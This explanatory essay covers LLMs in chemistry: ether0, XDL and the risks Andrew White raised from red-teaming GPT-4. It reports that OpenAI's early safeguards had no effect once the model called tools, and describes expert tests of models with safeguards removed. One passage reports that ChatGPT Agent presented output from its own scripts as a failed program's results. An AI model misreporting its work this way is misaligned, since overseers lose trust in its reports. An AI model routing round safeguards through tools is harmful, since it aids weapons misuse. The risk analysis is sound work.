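The ether0 model beat the general models it was compared with, including o1, on every type of problem that required writing out an answer, and roughly matched o1 on multiple-choice questions. It also beat four human contractors, who could use a drawing program but not look anything up. In reaction prediction, it reached 70% accuracy after training on 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1% on the same test.

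Some of these scores are less reliable than they look. For solubility and for planning a synthesis step, another machine-learning model checked the answers, so an answer counted as correct if that model accepted it. During training, ether0 also increasingly proposed molecules with undesirable fragments, and Narayanan and colleagues had to add a reward for more sensible ones.

The result supports White's thesis in one important way, because it shows that working through a chemistry problem in words helps, at least for this model. Narayanan and colleagues trained a second version on the same answers with the reasoning removed, and it did worse on most tasks. The words are not always English, though. FutureHouse's *ether0* announcement says the reasoning can drift between languages and include invented terms. In one example, the model made up the name "quercetin-C" for quercetin, a plant pigment,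 with an extra methyl group, apparently because it had not learned that chemists call this compound azaleatin.

But ether0 is a poor natural-language interface. After its chemistry training, it could no longer hold a conversation or follow general instructions, and Narayanan and colleagues did not train it to call tools. FutureHouse offers it as a tool for other agents, so the chemist talks to a general LLM, which passes molecular problems to ether0. White's 2023 argument relied on general LLMs that could get their chemistry from elsewhere, but his own group found it worth building a specialized chemistry model for general LLMs to use.

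### Cronin's case for code

Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, thinks chemistry needs a different kind of language, with syntheses published as code that different machines can run with the same outcome. In *Chemistry is stuck in the dark ages* (2026), republished in the Jamaica Gleaner, Cronin points out that a synthesis that works in one laboratory often fails in another. Chemists publish their methods as prose, which leaves out much of the context, timing and error correction that made them work. An LLM trained on that prose inherits its gaps, and can propose thousands of molecules that nobody knows how to make. Cronin's code would include conditions, loops and error handling. Cronin has a commercial stake in this through Chemify, a company that grew out of the Glasgow group.

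The group's language is called XDL, and *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes how it breaks a synthesis into basic steps that a machine can execute without ambiguity. A separate program reads the XDL script and a map of the equipment and its connections, then translates each step into commands for that machine, so the same script can run on different hardware. A robot can't follow an instruction like "stir gently" until somebody turns it into a speed, and with XDL somebody has to do that explicitly.

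Many chemists lack the coding skills to write XDL, but an LLM could write it for them. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a broad review, describes using LLMs to translate ordinary written procedures into formal ones. Cronin's own group now works this way. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2026 system in which an LLM extracts procedures from published papers and rewrites them in a machine-readable chemical language. The system then checks that the available hardware can carry them out and runs them on robots. If LLMs handled the translation, chemists could give instructions in English for machines to run as code, and Cronin and White would both be largely right.

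LLMs are getting better at this translation, but they often need help. AutoLabs, another 2026 system in the review, turns written instructions into files for a robot that dispenses liquids. Stronger reasoning models cut its errors in quantities by more than 85%. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (September 2026), Yoo, Huang and colleagues asked seven models to turn SMILES strings directly into a synthesis plan in a formal planning language. None produced a working plan. Yoo and colleagues then split the task into stages: match each molecule to a label, list what each reaction uses and makes, and only then write the formal plan. With these stages, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 produced a working plan every time, and the route was correct in 98.6% of cases. All the reactions came from a known set, so the test measured translation and gives little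 evidence of whether the models could have invented the routes.

Translation also can't recover details the original chemists left out. If a paper doesn't give the stirring speed, an LLM that converts it to XDL has to guess one, and the guess will look like a measured value in the script.

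## What dangers did White warn of, and what has happened since?

The University of Rochester's summary of White's article names only one danger, hallucination. An invented stirring speed is a minor case of it. White's warnings about weapons come from his work on OpenAI's red team and the interviews he gave about it.

### What White found on the red team

In April 2023 the Financial Times published interviews with some of the experts who had tested GPT-4 before its release. According to Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, White connected the model to plug-ins that let it search scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and found that the combination could help with harmful chemistry. He said GPT-4 would give everyone "a tool to do chemistry faster and more accurately", but that there was also "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry", a risk he thought already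 existed.

OpenAI described a test of this kind in GPT-4's system card, a document that reports how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. The card included few specifics about weapons. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, reported for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists an OpenAI researcher's explanation that the company wanted to inform readers in good faith without informing bad actors. This is a good reason to omit details, but without them outsiders can't judge how good the model's chemistry was.

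White gave a fuller account about two years later on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*. For the first month, GPT-4's answers to dangerous questions alarmed him because they were coherent and looked convincing. Then he drew the structures, traced the atoms from step to step, and saw that the model had made up the chemistry. For the next couple of months he thought there was little to worry about. He became alarmed again around the start of December 2022, when he began connecting tools to the model.

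### Why tools change the risk

GPT-4's mistakes had given some protection against misuse, since anyone who followed its made-up syntheses would have failed. Tools prevent many of those mistakes because the LLM no longer has to work out the chemistry by itself.

Addressing one of White's two warnings can therefore worsen the other danger. His article treated hallucination as a problem for the field to overcome, and attaching tools to models was the best remedy anyone had in 2023. But tools that make a model's chemistry more reliable also do so for people with bad intentions.

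White also found that the safeguards OpenAI was building "had no influence whatsoever once you started doing tool calling", probably because they targeted what the model itself wrote, whereas an agent gets much of its chemistry from outside the model. He was describing unfinished safeguards rather than those in the released product. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had tested plug-ins before launching them, and Murgia writes that the red team's findings allowed the company to keep such results out of the public version. OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that "many risks still remain".

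Other testers also worried about plug-ins, but for broader reasons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, feared that plug-ins would leave people "out of the loop" as chatbots began to act on bank accounts and private data.

### Is information the main obstacle?

Gaulkin's article appeared two weeks before the Financial Times story, so the doubters it quoted were not responding to White. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations had tested GPT-4 for about ten hours and "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted such a weapon. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks was glad that OpenAI had listed information as only one of several things a weapons programme needs. GPT-4 did not seem to Lim to offer much help with the scientific work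 that comes after getting the materials.

Kahn's verdict is less relevant to White's warning than it seems. She had tested GPT-4's usefulness for disinformation, hacking and corrupting military data, not for chemistry. She also made an exception for a model "hooked up to other systems", and White's warning was entirely about such models. White and Kahn more or less agreed that GPT-4 on its own was not much of a threat.

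Burden also conceded that the model could cut the time research takes. OpenAI's testers considered this a key risk. They found that GPT-4 could find public but obscure information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. But Gaulkin notes that nobody had rigorously compared the model's speed with that of other search methods, so in 2023 people could only guess how much time it saved.

The most direct reply to White came from a chemist who blogs as Chemjobber (2023). Chemjobber was responding to another outlet's retelling of the Financial Times interview, and the passage quoted in the post omits the benefit White had named. Chemjobber "can't be very excited about this" because procedures for making explosives are already in the open literature, and anyone who finds one still has to get the precursors, the chemicals that go into the synthesis.

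The first reason is only partly convincing, and Chemjobber concedes that a chatbot would make such procedures a lot easier to find. A published procedure is of little use to someone who can't find or follow it, and an LLM helps with both.

The point about precursors is stronger, because an LLM can't supply a controlled chemical. One of the plug-ins in White's test searched for manufacturers, but finding a company is much easier than getting it to accept a suspicious order.

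Remote laboratories weaken this argument somewhat. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, points out that their customers can send instructions over the internet without handling any chemicals. Authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may then see only part of the activity. The obstacle moves to the laboratory, which has to decide which customers to accept and what to make.

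### ChemCrow's safeguards

White and his collaborators built several safeguards into ChemCrow, the agent they posted in the same month as the interview. When a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow automatically checks whether the molecule is listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It also checks a list of weapons precursors from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls. If the molecule is on either list, the agent stops. Bran and colleagues also show it declining to suggest compounds that resemble a controlled chemical.

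Another check looks for explosives and gives a warning or an error. A third tool summarises a substance's hazards to people and the environment, and states whether it is controlled. GPT-4 may fill gaps in the database as long as its output discloses this. That is an odd allowance for a safety tool, because GPT-4 readily made things up. The agent's instructions also require it to look up safety information before continuing with a task.

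These measures deal best with accidents and with requests for well-known dangerous substances. Checking requests against a list misses any substance that isn't on it. Most of the paper's discussion of risk is about untrained people hurting themselves or trusting bad reasoning, and much less is about people who mean harm. The team also released an open-source version of ChemCrow and has little control over how others run it.

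Bran and colleagues leave the remaining safeguards to other people. They suggest expert review of the agent's recommendations and controls on who can use such systems, and they ask users to check its answers against the literature. They also note that human operators already supervise automated laboratories closely. That was true of their own project, in which IBM gave the team limited access to its robotic laboratory, solely for the syntheses in the paper. This arrangement was probably a better safeguard than anything in the software, but it protects only IBM's laboratory.

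### The White House briefing

According to *Automating Science*, Latent Space's notes to a 2026 podcast with White, the ChemCrow paper caused "a storm of anxiety" about AI and weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, reportedly presented it to the president in a 30-minute slot, and officials from "three-letter agencies" reportedly asked White how it would change the "breakout time" for nuclear weapons, which usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

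All this comes from White's recollection, as summarised by the podcast's hosts, who date ChemCrow a month too early. If the story is right, officials took the subject seriously, but that doesn't show they found the danger to be real. The nuclear question suggests that they were thinking about AI agents in general, because a program that plans organic syntheses is of little use to a nuclear programme.

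### Chemical risk, measured with biology tests

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and use outside data. It was the first product the company classified as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. According to Fortune (2025), the label means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

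OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the label as a precaution. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model past it even if no single improvement looked important.

OpenAI bases the chemical half of the label almost entirely on biological tests, which it concentrates on because biological threats could be more severe. This is a sensible way to decide when to switch on safeguards, but it reveals little about a model's ability in chemistry, which can differ greatly from its ability in biology. White noticed such a gap when he helped test OpenAI's o1. He told The Cognitive Revolution that o1 was "very close" to planning laboratory work in biology but "still not there" in chemistry. Biological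 tests would have overstated the chemical danger of a model like that, and they could understate the chemical danger of a newer model with good chemistry tools.

The biological tests partly support the sceptics. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. They said some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. In a separate test, the agent failed to get a biological design program working, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the program's results. As with ChemCrow, access to tools did not eliminate hallucination.

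OpenAI has kept the precaution in place for later models, including the versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released in August 2026.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce or obtain known weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it could substitute for the few specialists capable of developing new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as past the lower threshold but not the higher, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the same two thresholds.

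All the automated tests in the September assessment were biological, but Anthropic also asked chemistry specialists to try the model with its safeguards removed. They rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Chemjobber wrote something similar in 2023. The ratings are so few and so far apart that the result depends mostly on which experts Anthropic asked.

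Reviewers from both fields found that the model still guessed at some figures, including yields, and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. Hallucination therefore still hindered the least expert users, the group the lower threshold concerns. Anthropic runs automatic filters on conversations as they happen and controls who may be exempted from them, rather than relying on hallucination for protection. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. It has also restricted access to some of the model's research abilities, but those restrictions apply to biology.

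### What the OPCW's advisers recommend

A group of 15 OPCW advisers, which worked through 2025, looked at chemistry directly. It concluded that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also concluded that automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill, which OpenAI's biology experts thought a beginner would lack.

Most of this is a judgement about where the technology is heading, based on published reviews. In one of the few experiments the group cites, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which was not an LLM, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Someone would still have to work out how to make such a molecule, and then make it, before it could be used as a weapon. But the experiment fits Burden's concern in 2023, when he considered the direct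 use of AI to design harmful compounds a bigger risk than GPT-4.

The group found that some companies offer synthesis-planning tools with little or no check on who is using them. Possible remedies include verifying users' identities, screening requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The group recommends that OPCW staff keep a list of these companies and draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, for national authorities. It also suggests that the OPCW use the same kind of AI to identify dangerous chemicals that the treaty's lists don't yet include. But the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so whether the companies start checking their users will depend on national governments and the companies themselves.
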